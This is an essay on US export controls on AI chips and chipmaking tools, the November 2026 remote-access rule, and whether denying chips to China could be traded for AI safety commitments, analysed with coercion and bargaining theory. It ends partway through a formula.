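# Whether Denying AI Chips to a Rival Helps or Hinders AI Safety Agreements

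## AI chips, export controls and safety commitments

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted China's access to the computing power that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs by limiting which AI chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy. In November 2026 it added limits on the computing time they can rent on American chips in other countries. The US and Chinese governments have also talked about the dangers of AI since 2024. A safety commitment is a state's promise to accept a limit, a procedure or an inspection to reduce the risks of AI. It is worth much more if both of the leading AI powers make it. It is not obvious whether denying chips to one of them makes such a commitment more or less likely.

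Part of the difficulty is that the same export control can serve different purposes. One is bargaining. China wants better chips, so it might make a safety commitment in return for a US licence to buy them. This works only if Washington is willing to give up the control and Beijing believes that it will.

Controls can instead be used to build a lead, which here means the number of months the follower (usually China) would need to match what the leader can do now. People who want controls for this purpose don't want to trade them away for concessions. They hope that a leader with more time will be able to be careful, or that a follower with little prospect of catching up will accept an agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a simpler reason for wanting a lead, calling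 it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks.

The main effect of export controls may be to provoke China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), citing CNN, reports that President Trump defended his Commerce Secretary's slowness to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. Trump said that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". If Beijing does react that way, each new restriction reduces the goodwill that a safety agreement would need.

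The three uses of chip controls conflict. Granting a chip licence as part of a bargain shortens the US lead, and Washington cannot win concessions with a control that it means to keep permanently.

### Why chips matter, and why a government can control them

An AI model works by performing a very long series of multiplications between tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built to draw video games, perform thousands of these multiplications at once, so they displaced ordinary processors for both training and running models. The chips improve quickly, but large models' demand for computing grows faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, has doubled about every 17 months. It puts the doubling time for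 large models' demand at six to ten months. Developers have to cover the difference with more chips, so the number a country can get matters as well as their quality. The resulting processing power is usually called compute, and compute denial means keeping a rival from buying, making or renting it.

Compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are all information, which is easy to copy and hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that set compute apart. Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run needs a physical site that draws a lot of power. Sellers can deny people access to it. Regulators can also count it, since the number of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

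Denying a rival AI chips works only because so few companies control the supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs by far the most widely used AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its American competitors AMD and Intel were closing the gap in performance, but not by enough to threaten its dominance. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its chips, using production processes tailored to Nvidia's designs, and very few factories could do the same work. Those factories depend on a handful of toolmakers, the best known of which is ASML, a Dutch company whose extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. A government that can pressure any one of these companies can cut off supply to everyone who depends on it.

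Most of this chain lies outside the United States, but US law reaches it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology or software can still need a US licence.

Ansari points out that export controls depend on abilities they do not provide, including checking how a buyer uses chips after the sale, spotting shipments routed through third countries, and stopping a buyer from pooling many weaker chips. These abilities fall far short of what is needed. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reported in *No Red Flags* that, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Given the power each chip draws, that is at least hundreds of thousands of chips. Ansari also expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, after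 which such controls would no longer be workable.

### Finished chips

The US controls come in three layers, and the oldest and most familiar covers the chips themselves. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and administers US export rules, described its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced computing chips. The bureau sorts chips largely by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

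The bureau used to apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for selling chips above the control threshold to China. Since a rule of 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), it has weighed each application on its merits for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. In early December 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence.

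An exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays, that production for China will not take factory capacity away from chips meant for the United States, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. None of these conditions depends on Chinese government promises about AI safety.

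The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in China than for the same chips in a country such as Malaysia.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That would be a large concession, but Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to their effort to build their own chip supply.

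### Chipmaking equipment

A second set of controls is meant to stop countries that cannot buy chips from making their own. The most important recent extension of these controls came in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a client note from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gave the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing the growth of its domestic chip industry, the second of which goes well beyond AI.

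The controls apply to equipment and supplies for making "advanced-node" chips. Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm, lists the bureau's criteria for these chips. Logic chips, which do the calculating, count as advanced if their manufacturing generation is 16/14 nanometres or smaller, or if their transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. Storage chips count if they have at least 128 layers, and working memory counts if its cells are small enough or packed densely enough.

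According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the December rule added eight entries to the US control list and revised eight more, covering chipmaking tools, the associated software and high-bandwidth memory. It also extended US law to more foreign-made goods. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and the processor is idle while it waits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth has doubled only about every three and a third years, far more slowly than processing speed, so bandwidth increasingly limits a system's performance. This suggests that high-bandwidth memory is a good target for export controls, since a Chinese factory that could make a decent AI processor would still need the memory to go with it.

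### Remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip had a simple, legal way around both sets of controls. It could rent time over the internet on a chip in another country, so that only data crossed a border. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the bureau concluded that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau repeated this view in 2014, long before people thought of renting computing capacity to train a frontier AI model.

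The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that narrows the gap, and it took effect three days later. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the current administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know it will provide a significant volume of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

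"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. A chip at the January ceiling scores just under 21,000, so the threshold is a little over 570 such chips, or around 760 H200s. Leading companies train their models on much larger clusters. Spreading a Chinese customer across several sites could keep each site below the threshold, but the rule partly prevents this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. Sites that aren't linked would seem not to be counted together, although they are least useful to a company training a single large model.

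The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence once it takes on enough Chinese business. An operator that was already serving Chinese companies at this scale has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shop or a social media feed shows next, because the bureau does not regard them as the same kind of security threat.

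The rule also restricts exports by destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US licensing system.

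The bureau justifies the whole rule on the grounds that advanced models might help a hostile military or intelligence service, citing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The interim rule is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and much of its effect will depend on how strictly the Commerce Department enforces it.

### What a state might promise in return

Safety commitments differ greatly in how much they demand of a state, and whether a state might make one in exchange for chips depends heavily on which commitment it is. Ranking them by how much they demand is useful, but the order is only rough. A development limit set far above anything a country plans to build demands nothing of it, while an incident report that exposes a military system could do it serious harm.

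The least demanding commitment is a channel for reporting incidents. Each government would agree to tell the other when, for instance, an AI system from its territory breaks into foreign computers on its own, so that the other does not mistake an accident for an attack. This would involve some embarrassment and some disclosure, but nobody would have to stop building anything.

Limits on military use are a bigger commitment because they bind armed forces in advance. According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on one at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. How much it restricts either side depends on its exact scope, which Bessent described in two ways in the same interview. One version requires humans to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", while the other requires this only for the launch of a "major military operation", which would leave many smaller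 decisions to machines. Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why it was possible, since keeping a human in charge does not require either country to have less capable AI.

Keeping dangerous models away from non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups, shifts the burden to companies. Developers would have to guard their models against theft and check who their customers are. They might also have to stop releasing the most capable models for anyone to download, since nobody can recall a model once people have copies. This would be a serious loss for companies that win users by giving models away. Both governments have reason to want such a rule, but neither can make it work alone. In discussing the sale of computing time, Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among other providers or countries.

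Limits on development itself require the greatest sacrifice, because a state that accepts them gives up commercially and militarily valuable abilities and loses badly if the other side cheats. Proposals for such limits usually rely on controlling compute. Ansari describes one by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", under which chips would carry a cap on the operations they may perform, and another by Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same features that let Washington deny chips to China, above all the small number of companies that make them, would also let inspectors keep count of chips under a treaty.

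Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least mature. Meters built into the chip to record how much computing it has done would need 18 months to four years of development and then about four more years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as electricity use, infrared images of buildings and cloud companies' billing records. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it cannot by itself show whether the machines inside are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

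## Deterrence, compellence and plain denial

Whether chip controls could win any of these commitments depends partly on what kind of pressure they put on China. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, drew the distinctions that later studies of coercion mostly start from.

### Brute force and coercion

A strong country can get some things without anyone's agreement, by seizing them or by keeping others away from them. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling called this brute force and included the power to "deny access" among its uses. Coercion, by contrast, depends on the victim's choice. The coercer threatens harm, or inflicts some and threatens more, and the victim can avoid the threatened harm by complying.

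Schelling wrote that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." The US government can, at least sometimes, keep a chip out of a Chinese data centre without Beijing's help. It can't use the same method to get China to report AI incidents or guard its models against theft, because Chinese officials and companies would have to do those things themselves.

The difference often lies in an act's purpose, since the act may look the same. Schelling's example is jail. A government that jails criminals to keep them off the streets measures its success by how many it has caught. If it wants to frighten people out of committing crimes, it would rather have empty cells. Similarly, an official who wants to slow Chinese AI will measure success by the chips that never arrived, while one who wants a safety commitment would like a reason to resume shipments.

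Coercion also needs some overlap of interests. If the coercer values the victim's pain more than anything the victim could offer, no bargain is possible. US officials who see a Chinese chip shortage as a goal in itself would need an enormous concession to give it up.

### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from doing something. Compellence, Schelling's term, is a threat or pressure meant to make someone do something or stop what they are already doing. Schelling explained why he thought compellence was harder than deterrence in "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*.

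One problem with compellence is that the coercer has to act first. A country can deter an attack by laying a minefield and waiting, perhaps indefinitely, but to force a retreat it usually has to start doing harm and continue until the other side moves. It therefore has to choose a kind of harm that it can also tolerate for that long. Chip controls cost American companies sales in China for as long as they last, so Washington's patience matters as well as Beijing's.

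A compellent demand also needs a time limit, because otherwise, in Schelling's phrase, "tomorrow never comes". The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Pressure that builds over time can serve the same purpose as a deadline. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied wishes, and their commanders had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew.

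This example is the closest of Schelling's to an export control used for bargaining. But it had advantages that chip controls lack. Anyone could see whether the troops had gone, and France could not quickly replace American supplies with its own.

Demands for action are often vaguer than demands for inaction. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" could mean almost anything. The vagueness is worse when the coercer demands a result and leaves the means to the target. Schelling mentions aid donors who tell a government to eliminate corruption. The government may try and fail, or succeed without trying, and the two sides can argue for years about whether it complied. A demand that China "make its AI safe" would have the same fault, which a demand to report certain incidents within three days would avoid.

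Giving in to a compellent threat is also conspicuous. The Soviet Union could deny that NATO had deterred it from invading Western Europe by saying it had never meant to invade, but it could not plausibly say that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba in 1962 anyway. Pressure therefore gives a government a reason to comply but also makes compliance more humiliating, and Schelling warned that the humiliation can outweigh the reason to comply. He suggested that a coercer might keep its demands private or somewhat vague to spare the target's pride. That would be difficult with most safety commitments, because nobody can check compliance with a vague commitment.

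The last difficulty is assurance, the credible promise that pressure will end if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target believes that stopping is safe. A deterrer shows this every day by not shooting. A coercer who says "move back a mile" must promise to hold its fire afterward and not demand a second mile, and it can offer little evidence in advance beyond its record of keeping its word. If compliance has to continue for years, as with almost any safety commitment, Schelling thought the coercer also needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the pressure. But a target that knows the pressure can resume has less reason to trust the assurance.

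According to Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of coercion by air power, the political scientist David Baldwin argued that compellence only looks harder than deterrence because people call the difficult cases compellence and the easy ones deterrence. Pape disagreed, arguing that changing a situation really is harder than preserving it. A 1986 study by Walter Petersen found that 24% of compellent threats succeeded, compared with 63% of deterrent ones, but the gap disappeared once Petersen allowed for what each side expected a war to cost. Pape added that the two sets of cases were not comparable.

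### Two meanings of denial

In discussions of chip policy, denial usually means keeping chips from China, but strategists often use the word for a way of changing an opponent's mind. In 1959, Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with harm that would outweigh any gain, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the attack fail.

Pape applied the same distinction to compellence, and wrote the target's decision as a sum:

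R = p(B) × B − p(C) × C

Here R is the value of continuing to resist, B is what the target could keep or gain by resisting, C is the harm it would suffer by resisting, and p(B) and p(C) are their probabilities. The target gives way when R falls below zero. Punishment works by raising C, and denial by lowering p(B).

Suppose a piece of territory is worth 100 to the target, its chance of winning is 60%, and fighting on will bring it losses of 40 whether or not it wins. Resisting is worth 60 − 40 = 20, so it fights. If bombing its supply lines cuts its chance of winning to 30%, resisting is worth 30 − 40 = −10, so it gives way, even though its losses from fighting would be no greater than before.

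Pape compared 33 strategic bombing campaigns and concluded that, in conventional wars, denial made coercion work, while punishing civilians rarely did. He also found that denial makes the target give up only what it can no longer get. In 1972, American bombing stopped North Vietnam's offensive, and Hanoi agreed to a cease-fire. It didn't agree to leave the parts of South Vietnam it already held, because the bombing hadn't threatened its control of them.

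A shortage of chips could amount to denial in both senses. It removes a capability whether or not Beijing consents. It might also persuade Beijing that its effort to match American AI will fail, in which case Pape's reasoning predicts that Beijing would abandon the effort. A mutual limit on development might then appeal to Beijing, since it would be giving up a race it expected to lose. The argument gives much weaker support for expecting other safety commitments, because a government that has despaired of catching up has no obvious new reason to report its accidents or let inspectors in. Pape also found that coercion almost always takes longer than the logic suggests, because governments are slow to recognise that their prospects have worsened and because delaying a concession is easier in domestic politics.

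### Threats, promises and what the target expects

Baldwin pointed out that whether an offer is a promise or a threat depends on the baseline, meaning what the target expected to happen anyway. If Beijing expects no chips, Washington's offer of some in return for a commitment is a promise. The same offer is a threat to withhold chips if Beijing expected to receive them unconditionally.

The two sides may not agree on the baseline. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that American threats over Taiwan in the 1950s were deterrent only from an American point of view. China saw the island as its own, so it saw the threats as forcing it to accept the division of the country. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) takes the situation on the ground as the baseline, regardless of who had the better claim. That is workable for territory, but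 chip controls have at least two plausible baselines. Washington can treat the current restrictions as normal and any relaxation as a favour, while Beijing can treat the open trade before October 2022 as normal, in which case the United States would be asking for concessions in return for restoring something China used to have.

### A test for compellence

By Schelling's reasoning, a restriction is compellent if it has four parts: a stated demand, a stated condition for relief, a deadline or a penalty that grows with delay, and a credible assurance that compliance will bring relief. Without a demand and a condition for relief, the target has nothing to comply with, and the restriction is plain denial. If only the time pressure or the assurance is missing, the restriction is still an attempt at compellence, but probably a poor one. Requiring a firm date would be too strict, because Sechser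 found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline.

The October 2022 controls fail the test. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (2025), a note from a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes their strategy as "freeze-in-place", holding China at a fixed level of chip performance to make the American lead as wide as possible. Neither that aim nor the one the Commerce Department stated gave Beijing anything to comply with. The burden of the controls does grow over time because the best chips keep improving, but it grows whatever Beijing does. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of a doubling in speed every 17 months implies that, if the ceiling had never moved, the ratio between Nvidia's best chip and the best permitted one would have grown nearly eightfold by December 2026.

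By contrast, the remote-access rule of November 2026 does contain a compellent threat, but to the data-centre operators that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale, not to China. The operators have 90 days to get a licence, so they know what to do, by when, and what they will avoid by doing it. The Commerce Department evidently knows how to write such a demand, but it has not written one for the Chinese government.

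Rhodium Group saw a different approach, which it calls a "sliding scale", in the 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Under this approach, American companies may sell better chips to China as Chinese companies learn to make better ones. The purpose is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and to deprive Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, of customers. China can get the controls loosened, but only by improving its own chipmaking, and Rhodium Group points out that this gives Beijing an extra reason to support its chipmakers.

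A sliding scale also raises the baseline. If Beijing expects the ceiling to rise every year or two without any concession, Washington can't offer the next increase in exchange for one. It can only threaten to withhold the increase, which Beijing would probably resent more than never having been offered it.

Some officials claimed in 2025 that the earlier ban on the H20 had been a bargaining chip all along. The ban was compellence in Schelling's sense only if somebody told Beijing this at the time, since the target has to know what behaviour will end the pressure. Rhodium Group suggests sorting US controls into "foundational" ones, which aim to hold back Chinese chipmaking, and "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes to trade away. But Beijing can't easily tell which kind it is facing if American officials disagree among themselves.

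An explicit offer of chips in exchange for a safety commitment would work better. Washington could, for example, offer to license a fixed number of chips each quarter for as long as Chinese developers reported serious AI incidents to a joint office within three days. The demand and the condition for relief would both be clear, and Beijing would lose another shipment each quarter it refused. The chips would have to be better than Nvidia's H200, which Chinese companies can already buy under licence and have mostly not wanted. Because H200 sales are already licensed, making them conditional on incident reporting would in practice be a threat to take existing licences away.

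Assurance is the weak point of such an offer, though quarterly shipments would help. After the first shipment, the United States would be in something like a deterrer's position, showing good faith by continuing to deliver and stopping only if the reports stopped. Beijing would still worry that Congress or a later president might end the arrangement, or that the next quarter's chips would come with a new demand.

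Pape's definition of coercion suggests an objection to the whole test. He held that coercion depends on the choice facing the target, whatever the coercer intended. Italy surrendered in September 1943, although the Allies had not expected any Axis power to give in before its final defeat. China might likewise offer a safety commitment in the hope of getting chips, even if nobody in Washington had asked for one. The test can't rule this out, because it only identifies whether the United States is trying to bring it about. But a policy that leaves Beijing to guess what it must do to get chips is unlikely to secure the commitment that Washington most wants.

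### How often military threats have worked

Sechser's dataset is the most systematic evidence on compellence. It covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Sechser also compared success rates for different kinds of challenger (the state making the threat).

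| Challenger | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| Did not | 48 | 12.5% |
| Was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Was not | 145 | 42.1% |

American threats have succeeded less often than average. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion and nuclear proliferation, gives their success rate as 18%, 29% or 31%, depending on whose count is used.

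It is strange that stronger states do worse. Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, published the objection that, if the data are right, military weakness helps in coercion, contrary to some 2,000 years of thinking about international relations. But these are simple comparisons, as Sechser acknowledges, and strong states may do worse because they make harder demands. Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that they do demand more, because a state that expects to win a war is more willing to risk one.

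*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) offers another explanation. The target expects that giving in to a threat would earn it a reputation for giving in, which may invite further demands. The challenger could make up for this harm by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate the harm and so don't offer enough. His main example is Stalin's demand for Finnish territory and bases in 1939. Finland refused, although it was far weaker, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland ended up ceding more than Stalin had first asked for.

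Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), agree that the fear of future demands is crucial, but they doubt that targets resist in order to look tough. They think a target refuses because it expects the challenger to demand more whether or not it complies, so it may as well keep what it has. If Sechser is right, Washington could overcome Chinese resistance by offering enough in return, and chips are an obvious thing to offer. If Cebul and colleagues are right, such offers will do little good until Beijing believes the demands will stop, and the United States would need a record of restraint to convince it.

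Cebul and colleagues tested their view by surveying American citizens about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands of the United States. The researchers varied China's power and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while past restraint made the assurances more believable. Respondents were most willing to comply with the demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The respondents were not officials, and the roles were the reverse of those in the chip dispute, but there is no obvious reason why Chinese leaders should be more trusting.

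### What carries over to export controls

The 41.4% figure does not estimate the chance that chip controls would win a safety commitment. Sechser counted only threats that came with explicit demands. The October 2022 controls had none, so he would have excluded them even if they had involved military force. He also excluded threats between states already at war, because a threat is different once violence has begun. Chip controls resemble those wartime cases in one respect, since the United States has already been inflicting harm for four years and can now mainly offer relief.

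The targets are also not much like China. Major powers threatened other major powers in only 20 of the 242 pairs of states in the data, and most targets were minor powers that could do little to hurt the challenger in return. China can retaliate, for instance by restricting the rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need. *Contra Schelling* argues more generally that the United States and China now depend on each other, and on other countries, in too many ways for coercion by the stronger power to work as it did in the Cold War.

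A chip embargo may also lose force over time if the target uses the years to build factories or find smugglers, whereas a threatened invasion remains just as frightening after three years of adapting to it. But a government that accepts a deal on chips gives up no territory, and may find the humiliation easier to bear. In most of these respects, economic sanctions are a closer comparison than a threatened invasion.

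The fear of further demands does carry over, because it depends on what the target believes about the coercer's intentions rather than on the weapon. *When Do Threats Work?* describes how this fear undermined American pressure on Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein concluded that he could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose the latter. In the 1980s, South Africa's government was under pressure both to give up nuclear weapons and to end apartheid, and it similarly expected that concessions on the weapons would bring no relief from sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad sanctions over apartheid.

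Chip controls have the same problem. A Chinese promise to report AI accidents would not remove the military and intelligence dangers that the Commerce Department cited to justify its November 2026 rule.

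## When a trade of chips for safety commitments is possible

Washington and Beijing would agree to trade chips for a Chinese safety commitment only if each preferred the trade to no deal, even if the commitment were clearly defined and Beijing believed the offer. Their preferences would depend on how much each values the chips and the commitment, and on what China could do with the chips afterward.

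### The bargaining range

The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to having no deal. The political scientist James Fearon illustrated it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two people who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100, so it is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to a fight.

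Suppose one side would win a fight with probability w, and that by fighting it would lose a and its opponent would lose b, measured as fractions of the prize. The first side prefers any share above w − a to fighting, and its opponent prefers any deal that gives the first side less than w + b. The range between these limits is a + b wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting. Since fighting always causes some loss, Fearon concluded that a range almost always exists, and that the puzzle is why states sometimes fail to settle within it.

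This conclusion doesn't apply to chip controls. If the United States and China make no deal on chips, the controls stay in place and no war follows. Some US officials may prefer that to any deal China would accept.

### Joining two disputes

Washington is unlikely to give up a chip control, or Beijing to accept a burdensome safety limit, without getting something in return. Issue linkage joins two separate disputes so that the sides can exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, treated it like any trade between people who value two goods differently. They also observed that in most of the well-known linkages proposed at the time, a country with a strong position on one issue was instead trying to use it to get its way on others. Washington could see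 an offer of chips for safety commitments as a fair exchange, while Beijing could see it as this kind of pressure.

Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or destroy a bargaining range. For example, two governments close to agreeing on a hotline for AI accidents might lose the agreement because someone attached chip sales to it and Congress objected.

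One advantage of trading chips is that a government can license any number of them. Fearon notes that states once traded land fairly freely. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Nationalism later made land much harder to divide and sell. China has no similar nationalist attachment to a particular number of chips.

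### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and in arbitrary units. The leader values a safety commitment at 6 and would lose 4 by relaxing its controls. The follower would gain 5 from the chips and lose 3 by making the commitment. If they trade, each has a net gain of 2. Each later row of the table changes one number.

| Change | Leader's net gain | Follower's net gain | Do both gain? |
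|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Yes |
| The leader thinks the follower is only 50% likely to comply | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 | No |
| The follower thinks relief is only 50% likely to last | 2 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 | No |
| Home-made chips cut the follower's gain to 2 | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | No |
| Relief costs the leader 7 because it shifts power | 6 − 7 = −1 | 2 | No |

If the leader thinks the follower will comply with probability p, the commitment is worth 6p to the leader. This must be at least 4 for the leader to accept the deal, so p must be at least two thirds. Because the decision depends on the leader's estimate, a follower that fully intends to comply can still lose the deal because it can't prove its intent. Inspections would raise the estimate, but if they cost the leader more than 2, they would cancel its entire gain from the deal.

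The follower is also unsure whether the relief will last. If it puts the probability at q, the chips are worth 5q to it. It will accept the trade only if 5q is at least 3, so q must be at least 0.6.

These thresholds assume a fixed number of chips. The two sides could instead negotiate the number, with the leader's loss and the follower's gain rising in proportion to it. Without any distrust, the bargaining range would run from 60% of the original shipment, which is worth 3 to the follower, to 150%, which is a loss of 6 to the leader. Distrust narrows the range because a doubtful leader will offer fewer chips and a doubtful follower will demand more. A deal is possible if p × q is at least 0.4. Two governments could therefore reach one if each put the other's reliability at 70%, but not at 60%.

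A wide range of acceptable deals makes it harder for the two sides to settle on one. Fearon's 1998 article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. If both sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the agreement will apply for longer.

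If the follower can make decent chips at home, imported ones may no longer be worth the safety commitment, however much the two sides trust each other. Sending more chips would barely help. At 150% of the original shipment, the follower would gain 3 from the chips and the leader would lose 6, so after counting the commitment, neither would be better off than without a deal. Adding a third issue might make the trade possible. With the original shipment, the deal leaves the leader 2 better off and the follower 1 worse off, so a tariff cut that moved 1.5 from the leader to the follower would leave each of them 0.5 better off.

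### When the payment is a source of power

In the last row of the table, the follower keeps its commitment perfectly and the leader still loses from the trade. Suppose 4 of the leader's loss of 7 is the same loss as before, and the other 3 is what it expects to lose in later disputes because the chips have made the follower stronger. The follower could promise not to use its new strength in those disputes. If the leader believed this, its loss would fall back to 4 and both sides would gain from the trade.

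The leader has little reason to believe the follower's safety commitment, because a stronger follower would have every incentive to press its advantage. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. It doesn't require deceit, and Fearon stressed that it can arise even between governments that understand each other's motives perfectly.

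Fearon's example is Stalin's demand for Finnish islands in 1939, which Sechser explained by Finland's fear of looking weak. Fearon put more weight on the islands themselves. They were tiny, but the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage of holding them to demand more. Most concessions don't have this drawback. If Washington traded lower furniture tariffs for a safety commitment, China would be a little richer but not much better at AI. Trading chips would give China part of the capability that the two countries are competing over.

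*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) shows when this kind of concession is still possible. In its model, two states divide territory over many rounds, and each state's share in one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. If power changes smoothly with territory, they never fight. The state under pressure slowly gives up territory in slices too small to be worth a war. In the simplest version, if a state values each round's benefits at 90% of the previous round's, it takes ten rounds to concede what it would have conceded in one if territory had no effect on power.

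Chips might work the same way. If the leader's loss of 7 shrinks in proportion to the shipment, sending 70% as many chips would reduce that loss to 4.9, and the chips would be worth 3.5 to the follower. The leader would then gain 1.1 overall and the follower 0.5.

Bargaining can fail if a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when it lets an army cross a river. With chips, the jump could come at a threshold, such as the number needed to train a model that changes the military balance. If a shipment took the follower past the threshold, the leader would lose nearly the full 7. A shipment that left the follower below it might be worth too little for the follower to make its commitment in return.

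Small concessions can add up to disaster for the side that makes them. Fearon found that if the odds of winning a war are very sensitive to territory, each concession weakens the side making it enough that the next is harder to refuse, until that side has almost nothing left. If the odds are less sensitive, the concessions stop at a rough balance. An American official who expects AI to speed up AI research, so that a small advantage quickly becomes a large one, will therefore fear a modest chip sale much more than an official who expects diminishing returns from extra chips would.

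Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several apparently different failures of bargaining have the same cause. They happen when power shifts too much, too quickly, compared with the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what the two sides have to divide, minus what each could secure by itself. For patient states facing a rival whose strength is about to grow, the condition for war is:

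Δ > d / (1 − d)

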